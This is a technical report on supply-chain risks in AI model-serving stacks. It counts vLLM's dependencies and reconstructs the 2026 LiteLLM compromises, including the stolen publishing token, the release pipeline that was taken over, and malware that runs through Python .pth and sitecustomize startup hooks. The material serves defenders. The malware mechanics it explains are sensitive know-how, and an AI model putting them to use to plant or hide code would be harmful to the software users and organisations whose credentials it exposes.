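# The attack surface of AI and machine-learning software stacks, and how to reduce it

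## What an AI software stack contains and how it can be attacked

An AI software stack is everything an organisation installs or downloads to run an AI application: the driver for its graphics processors (GPUs), an operating system, mathematical libraries, often hundreds of Python packages, the program that answers requests, and the model itself. The organisation usually writes only a small part of this. Chip makers, open-source volunteers, software companies and people who upload models to public hubs supply the rest, and any of them can make a mistake or lose an account to an intruder. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or data they trust and install.

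The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *attack surface* defines the term as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. An open network port is one example. In an AI stack, the boundary also includes artefacts, which are all the files the stack takes in and uses, such as packages, images, models and datasets. Here, attack surface therefore means every point where an attacker can put in data or code, or reach a flaw.

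### The layers of a GPU deployment

vLLM's *Using Docker*, an installation page for an open-source program that serves language models, gives a single command that starts a working server, and most of the stack appears in it. The command selects Nvidia's container runtime and all the machine's GPUs. It passes in a secret token for Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, and connects a folder on the host machine that stores downloaded models. It opens network port 8000. Last come the name of an image and the name of a model, the small Qwen3-0.6B.

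The bottom layer is the host, which consists of the machine, its Linux kernel, and Nvidia's driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU. The server runs in a container, a process that has its own file system and that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. A container has no GPU access by default, so Nvidia's container toolkit provides it. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the toolkit uses a thin wrapper around runC, the program that creates containers, to add a step after runC has created the container and before the container starts. This step reads the container's configuration and injects the chosen GPU devices. The driver and toolkit both work from the host's side of the isolation, so a flaw in either can expose the whole machine, and cleaning up the files inside the container does not fix it.

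The container gets its files from a container image, a packaged file system with everything the program needs. According to Docker's *What is an image?*, an image cannot be changed after it is created, and it consists of layers that each record a set of files added, changed or removed. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives an example with five layers. The first adds basic commands and a package manager, the second adds Python and its package installer, pip, the third adds the application's list of required packages, the fourth adds those packages, and the fifth adds the application's own code. A later layer can hide a file from the running program, but the file remains in the earlier layer.

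Most people build a container image by adding layers to a base image that someone else has made, and they inherit whatever is in it. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image for the machine-learning framework TensorFlow with 39 layers and 2.67 GB of compressed data. Every image built on top of it inherits any unused file or flaw in those layers.

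NVIDIA's *PyG Release 26.02* lists the contents of a 2026 image that illustrates the middle of the stack. Ubuntu 24.04 supplies the system packages, such as the shell and the package manager, along with Python 3.12. The next layer is the CUDA libraries, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs. cuBLAS does matrix arithmetic, cuDNN runs the standard operations of neural networks, and NCCL handles traffic between GPUs. Above them is the framework, PyTorch, which developers use to write and run models. The image listed in NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* also contains the complete PyTorch source code and JupyterLab, a notebook for running code from a web browser. A researcher may well want the notebook, but on a server that only answers requests it is bloat, the usual word for files or code that a given workload never uses.

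The rest of the image consists of other Python packages and the serving program. Operators often extend the image. vLLM's documentation describes how to add a layer for optional features such as audio, and how to install the development version of the Transformers library directly from its GitHub repository. An operator who installs the development version runs whatever code is in the repository when the image is built.

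The image usually does not include the model. In the vLLM command, the server fetches the model by name and stores it in the connected folder, so the operator cannot learn anything about the model by inspecting the image. Datasets enter the stack during training, or later as a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents that a running system searches before it answers. Operators can update the corpus without changing the model.

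Some checks that work on the lower layers of the stack also fail on models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and container images, from trained ones, such as model weights. A defender can read a script or regenerate an image from source, but cannot infer a model's behaviour by reading its weights, or regenerate those weights by repeating the training procedure, because each run produces different ones. A matching checksum therefore proves that the file arrived unaltered, but does not show how its maker trained the model.

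### Dependencies

A dependency is a package that other software needs. It is direct if the software lists it and transitive if another dependency brings it in. Someone who installs vLLM also gets mpmath, a library for high-precision arithmetic, because vLLM needs PyTorch, PyTorch needs the algebra package SymPy, and SymPy needs mpmath. PyTorch is a direct dependency of vLLM, while mpmath is a transitive one that most vLLM users have probably never heard of.

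To measure how far dependency chains reach, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers every job from data collection to monitoring. They included a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog, documented its use in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the chains to their ends yields 11,508 packages. The projects' own code comes to 82.6 million lines, and the packages they depend on add about 309 million, nearly four times as much.

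These totals describe a composite stack, and a single application would normally use a fraction of it. But they leave out GPU drivers and the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++. The distribution of the code may be more useful to know than its size. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, on which data preparation, training and serving all rely. An attacker who compromises a component there can reach all three.

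### Known vulnerabilities and the tools that find them

Suppose every version of an image-decoding library up to 4.1 writes past the end of its memory when it opens a malformed file, which lets whoever made the file run code on the server. Once someone discloses the flaw, it will normally get a CVE number, an identifier from the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. A flaw with a CVE number is a known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

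The flaw also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the score does not measure risk. NVD rates a flaw's innate properties, not how much it matters to a particular organisation. The picture library might score 9.8 and pose little danger to a text-only server that never opens pictures. A score can also be high because NVD lacks information. When a supplier announces a flaw but withholds all details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10.

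A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An entry might record the picture library, its version number (4.0) and its supplier. A scanner lists the packages in a software image, compares their names and versions with the catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and reports the matches. For the picture library, it would print the CVE number, the score and, if available, the version that fixes the flaw. Scanning is quick and takes few resources, but it misses any component absent from the inventory and any flaw absent from the catalogue, even though the catalogue grew fast during 2026.

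### Flaws that wait and code that acts

The flaw in the picture library is accidental and does nothing until somebody exploits it. An attack works only if the stack includes the vulnerable version, the application uses the faulty function, and the attacker can get a malformed picture to it. A defender can prevent the attack by updating the library, removing it, or refusing pictures from strangers. Configuration mistakes are much like this flaw, because an attacker still has to find and exploit them. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes model servers that their operators left without authentication, which lets any visitor use expensive GPUs or steal models, and web servers that mistakenly expose configuration files containing keys.

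An attacker who plants a malicious component doesn't need to connect to the server, because the victim downloads the component. Python packages can run code when they are installed or imported, and some model files can run code when a program loads them. This code runs with the permissions of whoever ran the installer or program. Closing port 8000 would not prevent this attack, but blocking the server's outgoing connections might stop the code from sending out stolen data.

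Scanners for known vulnerabilities mainly find accidental flaws, partly because the CVE Program's rules bar general-purpose malicious code from being counted as a vulnerability. A package that somebody wrote from scratch to steal passwords therefore gets no CVE number, but a legitimate product that an attacker has altered may get one. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 555 vulnerabilities under embedded malicious code.

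One of them, for the WordPress plugin Rank Math SEO PRO, came too late to prevent infections. Some copies of version 3.0.123 downloaded over about eleven hours on 15 and 16 October 2026 contained malware. The CVE record appeared on 19 October, more than three days after the last poisoned download. A scanner could still prompt a site's owner to investigate, but it could not identify infected sites by matching the plugin's name and version, because only some copies of that version were bad.

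The two dangers also require conflicting approaches to maintenance. The standard advice for accidental flaws is to update quickly, because attackers also read the catalogue of known flaws. But an operator who installs every new release within minutes will be among the first to receive a poisoned one. Having fewer components to update reduces both risks.

### Why the number of components matters

Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises a given package within a year. The package stays clean with probability 1 − p. If a stack has n packages and their fates are independent, all of them stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one turns malicious is

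1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000, the result is about 1% a year with 20 packages and about 9.5% with 200. When the result is small, it is close to n times p, so ten times as many packages carry nearly ten times the risk. Removing 50 of the 200 packages would lower the 9.5% to about 7.2%.

The value of p is only illustrative, and real packages differ enormously in how well their maintainers protect them. For the 11,508 packages in the reference stack, the formula gives 99.7%, which mostly shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

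The assumption that packages are compromised independently is the weaker one, because one person often maintains several packages and one automated build system may publish many. Suppose that 20 maintainers look after ten of the 200 packages each, and that an attacker can get in only by taking over a maintainer's account, which poisons all ten. Each package still has a 0.05% chance of compromise, but the chance of any incident in the year falls from 9.5% to about 1%, and each incident produces ten malicious packages at once. Defenders therefore have as much reason to track the number of separate publishers as the number of packages.

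The formula also treats all packages as equally harmful, but what an attacker gains depends on which secrets the component can reach. Python does not isolate packages from one another, so a progress-bar library imported by the vLLM server can read the Hugging Face token as easily as vLLM itself can. vLLM's standard image for Nvidia GPUs also runs by default as root, the user with full privileges inside the container. A compromise is worse in a gateway library, which routes an application's requests to many model providers, because malicious code there sits in the path of every request, as *Securing the AI Agent* points out. Removing one package from a process that holds cloud credentials may reduce risk more than removing a dozen from a process that holds none.

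Defenders can shrink the attack surface in three broad ways. The first is to use fewer components, which reduces exposure to both accidental flaws and malicious code. The second is to choose file formats that cannot run code, which closes one route of attack through models and datasets. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can execute commands when a program loads a file. The third is to ship less in the container image, either by deleting what the workload never uses, known as debloating, or by building on a distroless image, which has no shell or package manager. This removes flaws and tools that an intruder might have used, but the smaller image will still contain any poisoned package that the server needs.

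## How many packages one model server brings in

vLLM is a good program to count because so many people install it. PyPI Stats' *vllm* shows about 3.2 million downloads a month, around December 2025, from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where Python installers look for packages by default. The metadata that vLLM (2026) published with version 0.21.0 on 15 May 2026 lists 69 direct dependencies. Version 0.12.0, from 3 December 2025, had 57. In the five months between the two releases the developers dropped two packages, the cluster framework Ray and the scientific library SciPy, and added fourteen, eight of them for GPU work and four for telemetry.

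Transitive dependencies are harder to count because their number varies with the machine and the day of installation. Chainguard's *vllm-openai*, a component list from a company that sells hardened images, has 617 entries for an image of the vLLM server, including operating-system components such as the Bash shell. Only three of the first thirteen Python packages on the list, in alphabetical order, are direct dependencies of vLLM 0.21.0. That sample is too small to extrapolate from confidently, and the image contains a slightly different version of vLLM. A few hundred Python packages in total, and at most 617, seems a reasonable guess.

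*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Arafat of ten package ecosystems, in which one declared dependency expanded to a median of 8 to 10 transitive ones. Multiplying that by the 69 declared dependencies overestimates the total, at 550 to 690, because the dependency trees overlap. If five packages need typing_extensions, the installer installs it only once.

### How one line becomes hundreds of packages

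Suppose a requirements file contains the single line `vllm==0.21.0`. The steps below describe roughly how pip, Python's standard installer, and uv, a faster alternative, both process it. The examples come from the metadata of version 0.21.0, including IBM's *vllm-0.21.0+cpuppc64le1 metadata and description*, which covers a build without GPU support.

1. The installer finds the release on PyPI and chooses a file that suits the machine's processor, operating system and Python version. This is normally a wheel, an archive of ready-to-run files.
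2. It reads the dependency list in the wheel's metadata and skips entries that do not apply. vLLM needs the small library six, for example, only on Python 3.12 and later.
3. It adds any extras the user asked for. An extra is a named group of optional dependencies. Someone who writes `vllm[bench]` also gets pandas, SciPy and four other packages for benchmarking.
4. For each package on the list, it picks the newest version that meets the conditions so far, reads that version's own dependency list, and adds those packages too.
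5. If two conditions clash, it goes back and tries an older version of something. It stops when every package has a version that meets all the conditions, or gives up if there is no such combination.

A Python environment can hold only one version of each package, so that version must meet every condition set on the package. IBM's build sets two conditions on the packaging tool setuptools. One allows versions from 77.0.3 up to but not including 81, and the other allows only 77.0.3, so the installer has to choose 77.0.3.

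vLLM's developers control some of their dependencies tightly and leave most of them open:

| Condition on the version | Direct dependencies of vLLM 0.21.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One exact version | 16 | PyTorch 2.11.0 |
| Lower and upper limit | 5 | setuptools, at least 77.0.3 and below 81 |
| Lower limit only | 26 | requests, at least 2.26.0 |
| None | 22 | NumPy |

So 48 of the 69 accept any future release, unless another package in the tree rules it out. Two people who install the same version of vLLM, 0.21.0, a day apart can end up with different software, because any of those 48 packages, or any of their dependencies, may have had a release in between. A poisoned release would get in the same way.

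The 16 exact conditions prevent this, but they also delay fixes. If PyTorch's developers fix a flaw in version 2.11.1, an installer cannot combine that version with vLLM 0.21.0. Operators must wait for a new vLLM release or override the condition and risk breaking something. The wait may be short, since vLLM had 15 releases between 20 January and 15 May 2026, but each release also changes other things.

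The usual remedy is a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package in a working installation, including transitive dependencies. Later installs reproduce the same set until somebody regenerates the file. This lets the operator decide when to accept new packages, but it doesn't make any of them safer.

An installer can also be tricked into fetching a malicious package that has the same name as the intended one but comes from a different source, a technique known as dependency confusion. In December 2022, a malicious package called torchtriton appeared on PyPI, impersonating a package of the same name from a private source. It stole data from thousands of PyTorch users (Red Hat, 2026, *Build more secure, optimized AI supply chains with Fromager*).

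vLLM's own recipe for building its container image was open to the same attack until version 0.22.1, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-227* (2026). The recipe took one package from its developer's separate index, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI. By default, uv stops at the first index that has a package, but the recipe had switched it to search all of them for the best match. Anyone who registered the name with a suitable version number could have run code as root during the build and put a backdoor in the resulting images. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026) points out that the flaw gives no way to attack a vLLM server that is already running.

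### Code without an entry in the package list

A package count gives the same weight to the package six, which is a single short file, as to PyTorch. It also leaves out compiled code that is bundled in a wheel but not listed as a dependency. For example, a vLLM build recipe for the Nix package manager, mirrored on Tangled, downloads the source code of CUTLASS, Nvidia's matrix multiplication library. Any CUTLASS code that vLLM uses is compiled into vLLM's own files, where a scanner will probably miss it.

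A model server can contain a lot of GPU code. The vLLM 0.29.0 wheel for ordinary Linux servers is 316 MB, while IBM's build of 0.21.0 without GPU support is 38 MB. The versions and processors also differ, but GPU code probably explains most of the gap. Zhang (2025) found in *Debloating Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning libraries contain separate code for the CPU and the GPU, and that the GPU code accounts for most of their size.

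Users can't easily check what is in a wheel. *Why you should use Fromager to build your Python dependency trees from source* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a wheel as the product of someone else's build system, made from source code the user may never have reviewed, with tools the user did not choose. PyPI can display provenance, a verifiable record of how a file was built or published, but the vLLM 0.29.0 files have none.

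Whether the count includes CUDA libraries depends on how the operator installs vLLM. Pip installs them as Python packages such as nvidia-cublas-cu12, in versions that PyTorch pins. In the container that NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02* describes, they come from the base image. Either way, the versions have to match. vLLM's *Downgrade default CUDA version to 12.8 for PyTorch cu128 compatibility* describes a runtime conflict that occurred because vLLM's files required CUDA 12.9 while PyTorch's brought in a library from 12.8. The vLLM developers moved their default back to 12.8. An operator who wants a security fix in a CUDA library may therefore have to wait for both PyTorch and vLLM to support the fixed version.

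Build tools are missing from the count too. Red Hat gives the example of stevedore, a library for managing plug-ins. Installing it brings in one dependency, pbr, but building it also requires setuptools, which runs code on the build machine and can change what goes into the wheel. In 2024 attackers used a build step that downloaded outside code to put a cryptocurrency miner in the official package of ultralytics, a computer-vision library. Test tools raise a similar problem. vLLM's developers keep a separate locked list of packages for testing, which run on the developers' machines but never reach users.

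Organisations that don't trust other people's wheels can build their own. pip can compile packages from source, but it needs prebuilt build tools to start, because building setuptools requires setuptools. Red Hat's open-source tool Fromager rebuilds the whole dependency tree, including the build tools, and can cut off network access during compilation. That might have stopped the ultralytics attack, but it would not remove malicious code already in the source.

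Building a model server's packages from source takes a lot of work. *pip install vllm* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a PyTorch stack for AMD GPUs with more than 25 packages, all of which have to be built from source in compatible versions. Red Hat's engineers once shipped a build of the xFormers library without AMD GPU code because one environment variable was missing. The package installed normally, and vLLM crashed weeks later.

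### Package dependency and package reach

Zhang and colleagues use two measures of a package's place in a network. The package dependency of p, PD(p), is the set of packages that p relies on, directly or transitively. The package reach of p, PR(p), is the set of packages that rely on p, directly or transitively.

Take vLLM, the client libraries openai and anthropic, the data-checking library pydantic, and annotated-types, a small package that pydantic needs. vLLM lists openai, anthropic and pydantic as direct dependencies, and both client libraries need pydantic as well. Within this group of five, the sizes of the two sets are:

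| Package | Relies on | Number of packages that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 4 | 0 |
| openai | 2 | 1 |
| anthropic | 2 | 1 |
| pydantic | 1 | 3 |
| annotated-types | 0 | 4 |

vLLM has the most ways in, since an attacker could reach it through any of the other four. annotated-types has the widest reach. Few people ever choose to install it, but malicious code in it would arrive with every other package in the table.

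Removing a dependency often saves fewer packages than one would expect. The anthropic package relies on two others, but removing it from vLLM would eliminate only anthropic itself. Both others would remain because openai and vLLM still need pydantic. To find how many packages a removal saves, one has to resolve the dependency tree with and without the package and compare the results.

In the 15 machine-learning containers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the operating-system packages scored higher on both measures than the Python packages. They also found that Python packages close to the ones a task used tended to have more dependencies than those further down, with a correlation of −0.57 between depth and the size of PD. Packages with a wide reach are attractive to remove, but removing them is also riskier.

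### How flaws spread through AI packages

In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured reach across a much larger network. They searched PyPI and NPM, the equivalent index for JavaScript, for terms such as "LLM" and "Chatbot", and found 54,393 packages. A language model sorted these, and human reviewers decided the unclear cases, leaving 13,486 packages with 28,704 dependency links. In a manual check of 270 packages, the sorting was 94.8% accurate. They then matched 180 vulnerabilities to the packages they affect.

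The network is extremely uneven. It consists of 2,571 trees, each starting from a package that depends on nothing else in the network. The median tree has 2 packages and the largest has 5,205. The five best-connected packages have an average of 1,207 dependents. A critical vulnerability affects an average of 142.1 packages in the second layer of a tree and 237.8 in the third. Problems in the Transformers library can reach more than 1,300 packages.

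These figures show how many packages a flaw might affect. An attacker could surely exploit fewer, because a program can depend on Transformers without ever calling the faulty function. But the researchers left out general-purpose packages, so the network understates how many dependencies AI software shares. A flaw in a package like NumPy may well affect more software than a flaw in any package they counted.

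*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. The import statements in the code referred to 388 third-party packages and 94 modules from Python's standard library. About 60% of the 482 appeared in only one repository. Thirty of the repositories had a file that declared dependencies, with an average of 11.9 entries. About three-quarters of the models with such files included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Many of these repositories hold research code from several years ago, so a maintained server should have fewer known vulnerabilities.

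The findings on timing seem more important to me than the three-quarters figure alone suggests, but they apply to the packages, not the repositories.

Half of the vulnerabilities stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version came out, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Scanners can't report them during that time. Staying on an old version also gives little protection, because in the median package with reported vulnerabilities, 87.5% of versions were affected.

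### The case for keeping dependencies

Shared code has security advantages. When thousands of organisations use the same library, a flaw that any of them finds can be fixed once for everybody, and the rest can learn through the CVE system that they need to update. A company that writes its own replacement has to find its own mistakes, which no scanner will flag. Copying a function out of a library is worse, because the copy keeps any flaw in the function but lacks the package name that a scanner would match.

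How much this helps depends on whether people update. Liu and colleagues found that half of the version updates they studied came within 11 days of a clean release, but only 17.3% of the models had any merged code changes related to vulnerabilities. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites a 2018 study in which 81% of projects kept outdated dependencies even after security advisories. Fixes can also come late. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites an analysis of 698 Python packages in which more than half of the vulnerabilities had no fix when they became public.

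None of this helps much against a malicious release, where a popular package gives the attacker more victims. It is probably sensible to reserve shared libraries for work that is hard to get right, such as cryptography, image decoding and numerical computing, and to question those that save only a few dozen lines of code.

### Ways to cut the tree

The easiest way to reduce the number of packages is to leave out unused extras. A production server doesn't need the six packages in vLLM's benchmarking extra, and a text-only service doesn't need the audio extra. The risk is that a feature may fail when somebody first tries to use it. Leaving out vLLM's telemetry extra removes nothing in version 0.21.0, because the four packages it lists are already compulsory. Users also can't drop the extras that vLLM itself requests from other packages, such as the standard extra of the web framework FastAPI.

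Separating training from serving removes more packages from the server. Zhang and colleagues note that a serving system does not need features such as gradient calculation, and that organisations normally use each container for only one job. A team can therefore keep its dataset tools, plotting libraries and notebooks in a training environment and leave them off the server. It must then maintain two lock files and patch shared packages twice, and it may run into bugs when the two environments diverge. Both environments still include PyTorch and its training code.

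The same idea applies to the application that uses the model. A website that sends prompts to vLLM over the network does not need vLLM installed, and keeping the two apart means a malicious package in vLLM's dependency tree does not run alongside the website's customer database and payment keys. The package can still read the prompts, and the separation adds another service to run and secure.

An application can also replace a thin client library with direct web requests to the provider. Libraries such as openai and anthropic mostly turn function calls into these requests, which Python's standard library can also send. The gateway library LiteLLM, for instance, reaches Mistral's models without Mistral's own Python package. A developer who takes this approach has to write the retries, the error handling and the code for streamed answers, and keep up with changes to the provider's interface.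 This may take an afternoon for one provider and one type of request, but supporting ten providers amounts to writing a new client library.

Language models have made it easier to replace third-party packages with code that uses only the standard library. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* examined such replacements and found that, with a model's help, simple modules took one or two rounds, while whole subsystems needed a developer to guide the design first. Someone still has to maintain the new code, and a replacement removes a transitive package only if nothing else in the dependency tree needs it.

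## The LiteLLM compromises of March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program call more than a hundred language-model services through one interface, modelled on OpenAI's. A developer can import it as a library or run it as a gateway, a server that passes on an organisation's model requests, retries the ones that fail and records what each team spends. Attackers got malicious versions of it onto PyPI twice in 2026. They bypassed the release process of the company behind it, also called LiteLLM, in March but used that process in October.

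A gateway needs a valid key for every provider it calls. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch community site, explains that LiteLLM's gateway keeps these keys in one database, so anyone who breaks into that server can use every model account behind it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, about thirty times vLLM's. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, many users never chose LiteLLM, because CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and other AI frameworks install it as a transitive dependency.

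### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes their software. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group calling itself TeamPCP took over one of Trivy's service accounts on 19 March and published a poisoned release, version 0.69.4. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step for running the scanner in GitHub's build service. The poisoned scanner stole credentials from the machines that ran it. Build pipelines often hold the credentials for publishing software, so each victim could give the group a way into another project.

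Starting at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Neither version had been through LiteLLM's pipeline or had a matching GitHub release. PyPI accepted them because the uploader had valid credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them in encrypted form to an address that resembled the company's own.

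A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon investigated a machine that kept running out of memory and traced the problem to the new LiteLLM package. The malware started a second Python process, which triggered the malware again and started a third, and so on. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

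At 11:48 UTC a researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. The attackers, who had also taken over a maintainer's GitHub account, closed it at 12:49. Bots filled the discussion with stock phrases, which made up 293 of the 334 comments Boost Security counted. Within minutes of closing the warning, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

### Where the token leaked

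LiteLLM believes it lost the token through Trivy, which its pipeline used for security scans. The official advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) state this as fact. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* adds that LiteLLM's scanning script installed Trivy from Aqua Security's package repository without specifying a version, so the pipeline would have picked up the poisoned release automatically.

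Boost Security found no sign of this in the build logs. In every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March, the repository had delivered Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use the Trivy action either, so the redirected tags could not have affected them. If Trivy was the source, Boost Security thinks a developer or a build job most likely downloaded the poisoned program directly from GitHub or as a Docker image. It also notes that the LiteLLM maintainer who first publicly blamed Trivy added no new evidence, but linked to outside research, some of it Boost Security's own.

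Trivy still seems the most likely source. The same group attacked both projects within five days, and the build job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including LiteLLM's credentials for publishing on PyPI. But there is no sign in the sampled logs that the poisoned release was on any LiteLLM machine, and the remedy depends on how the attack reached LiteLLM. Pinning Trivy's version in the pipeline would have stopped the attack that JFrog describes, but it would not have protected a developer who downloaded the poisoned program to a laptop.

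### Python startup hooks

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in one of the gateway's files and ran only when a program imported that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup hook, so the malware could run without that import.

Whenever Python starts, it loads the `site` module, which searches the folder of installed packages for files ending in `.pth`. These files mainly list extra folders where Python should look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Some legitimate tools rely on this, such as those that measure test coverage. A package that installs a `.pth` file can therefore run code in every later Python process in the same environment. Boost Security notes that the only way to opt out is to start Python with the `-S` flag. That flag also stops Python from finding installed packages in the usual way, so most programs can't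 use it.

The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran even if an agent framework had installed the package as a dependency and the application never imported it. It also ran in unrelated scripts that shared the environment, and in pip, which is itself a Python program. This is presumably why PyTorchKR tells victims of the October attack to delete the malicious files before using pip to install a clean version.

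Singh (2026) found a credential stealer in a `.pth` file and a backdoor in `sitecustomize.py` in the October release, as described in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. Python imports `sitecustomize.py` at startup if it exists, and the file is meant for an administrator's local settings. The Microsoft researchers Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware could also load further code from a remote server.

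### How long the March versions were available, and who was hit

LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. Snyk put it at about three hours, ending at about 13:38 UTC, in a text reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. PyPI reported 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable of the three, since its staff carried out the quarantine and hold the records. By that figure, the package was available from 10:39 to about 13:11. The 40-minute figure can't be right, because the first user report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and Boost Security found that the package had still not been withdrawn at 12:49, more than two hours after the upload. Snyk's estimate is close to PyPI's and seems to use a later end point. The 40-minute figure still appeared in news coverage, including SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*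 (2026), published in August.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. It estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 to 50% of installations must have taken the newest version available. Fewer machines were probably affected than the download count suggests, because an automated pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

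The most quoted victim count comes from the security company CloudSEK (2026), which announced on 12 August that it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that may have been affected, along with 434,000 software pipelines. SC Media's headline left out the "may", but its article includes CloudSEK's warning that the figures are reconstructed exposure and need independent verification. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* gives the size of the leaked data as 153 GB. Infostealers, a website about credential theft, analysed the raw data separately and matched 118,829 pipeline runs to nearly 2,500 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco.

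The two analyses support each other on whose secrets were in the stolen data, but neither count shows how many of those organisations an attacker later broke into. The 434,000 pipelines also far outnumber the 119,000 downloads, so they can't all be machines that fetched LiteLLM from PyPI that morning. Part of the difference might be explained by copies from companies' internal mirrors, or by victims from other stages of the campaign, which according to Datadog had already reached Trivy, the JavaScript index npm and the security company Checkmarx.

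### The new release pipeline

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week while the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs helped with a forensic review, as LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* reports. The company then rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

- Security scans and unit tests run in isolated environments, so a poisoned scanner should no longer be able to reach the publishing credentials.
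- Testing and releasing take place in separate repositories.
- PyPI releases use trusted publishing. The project tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token each time it runs. There is no permanent token for a thief to take.
- Nobody can change what a numbered Docker release tag refers to after publication.
- The pipeline signs every Docker release image.

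These were sensible responses to the March compromise, and most of them match what PyPI recommends to maintainers. They protect against someone who steals a publishing token or corrupts one step of the build, but the October attacker controlled the GitHub organisation that contained the pipeline.

### October: the official pipeline publishes malware

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

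The agent tool needed GitHub access to propose code changes. The company had given it a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner instead of a service account with narrow permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the tool and took this token, which gave full control over all the company's repositories. GitHub issues such tokens after the two-factor login, so the attacker didn't face the extra identity checks that normally protect sensitive actions. PyTorchKR repeats the company's earlier explanation that the token came from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server, but Jensen and Wang's account replaces it.

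The attacker then ran workflows in internal repositories to extract more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Next, the attacker proposed a change to the release repository that would make it fetch the package from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change directly.

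The remaining control was a rule that normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the company's office, to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to get releases and bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though with more risk of somebody noticing.

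The result was LiteLLM 1.107.0, which reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it stole much the same kinds of secrets as the March versions, and also passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, according to the security company Wiz, cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

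Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. The October attacker remained unidentified.

### What a signature proves

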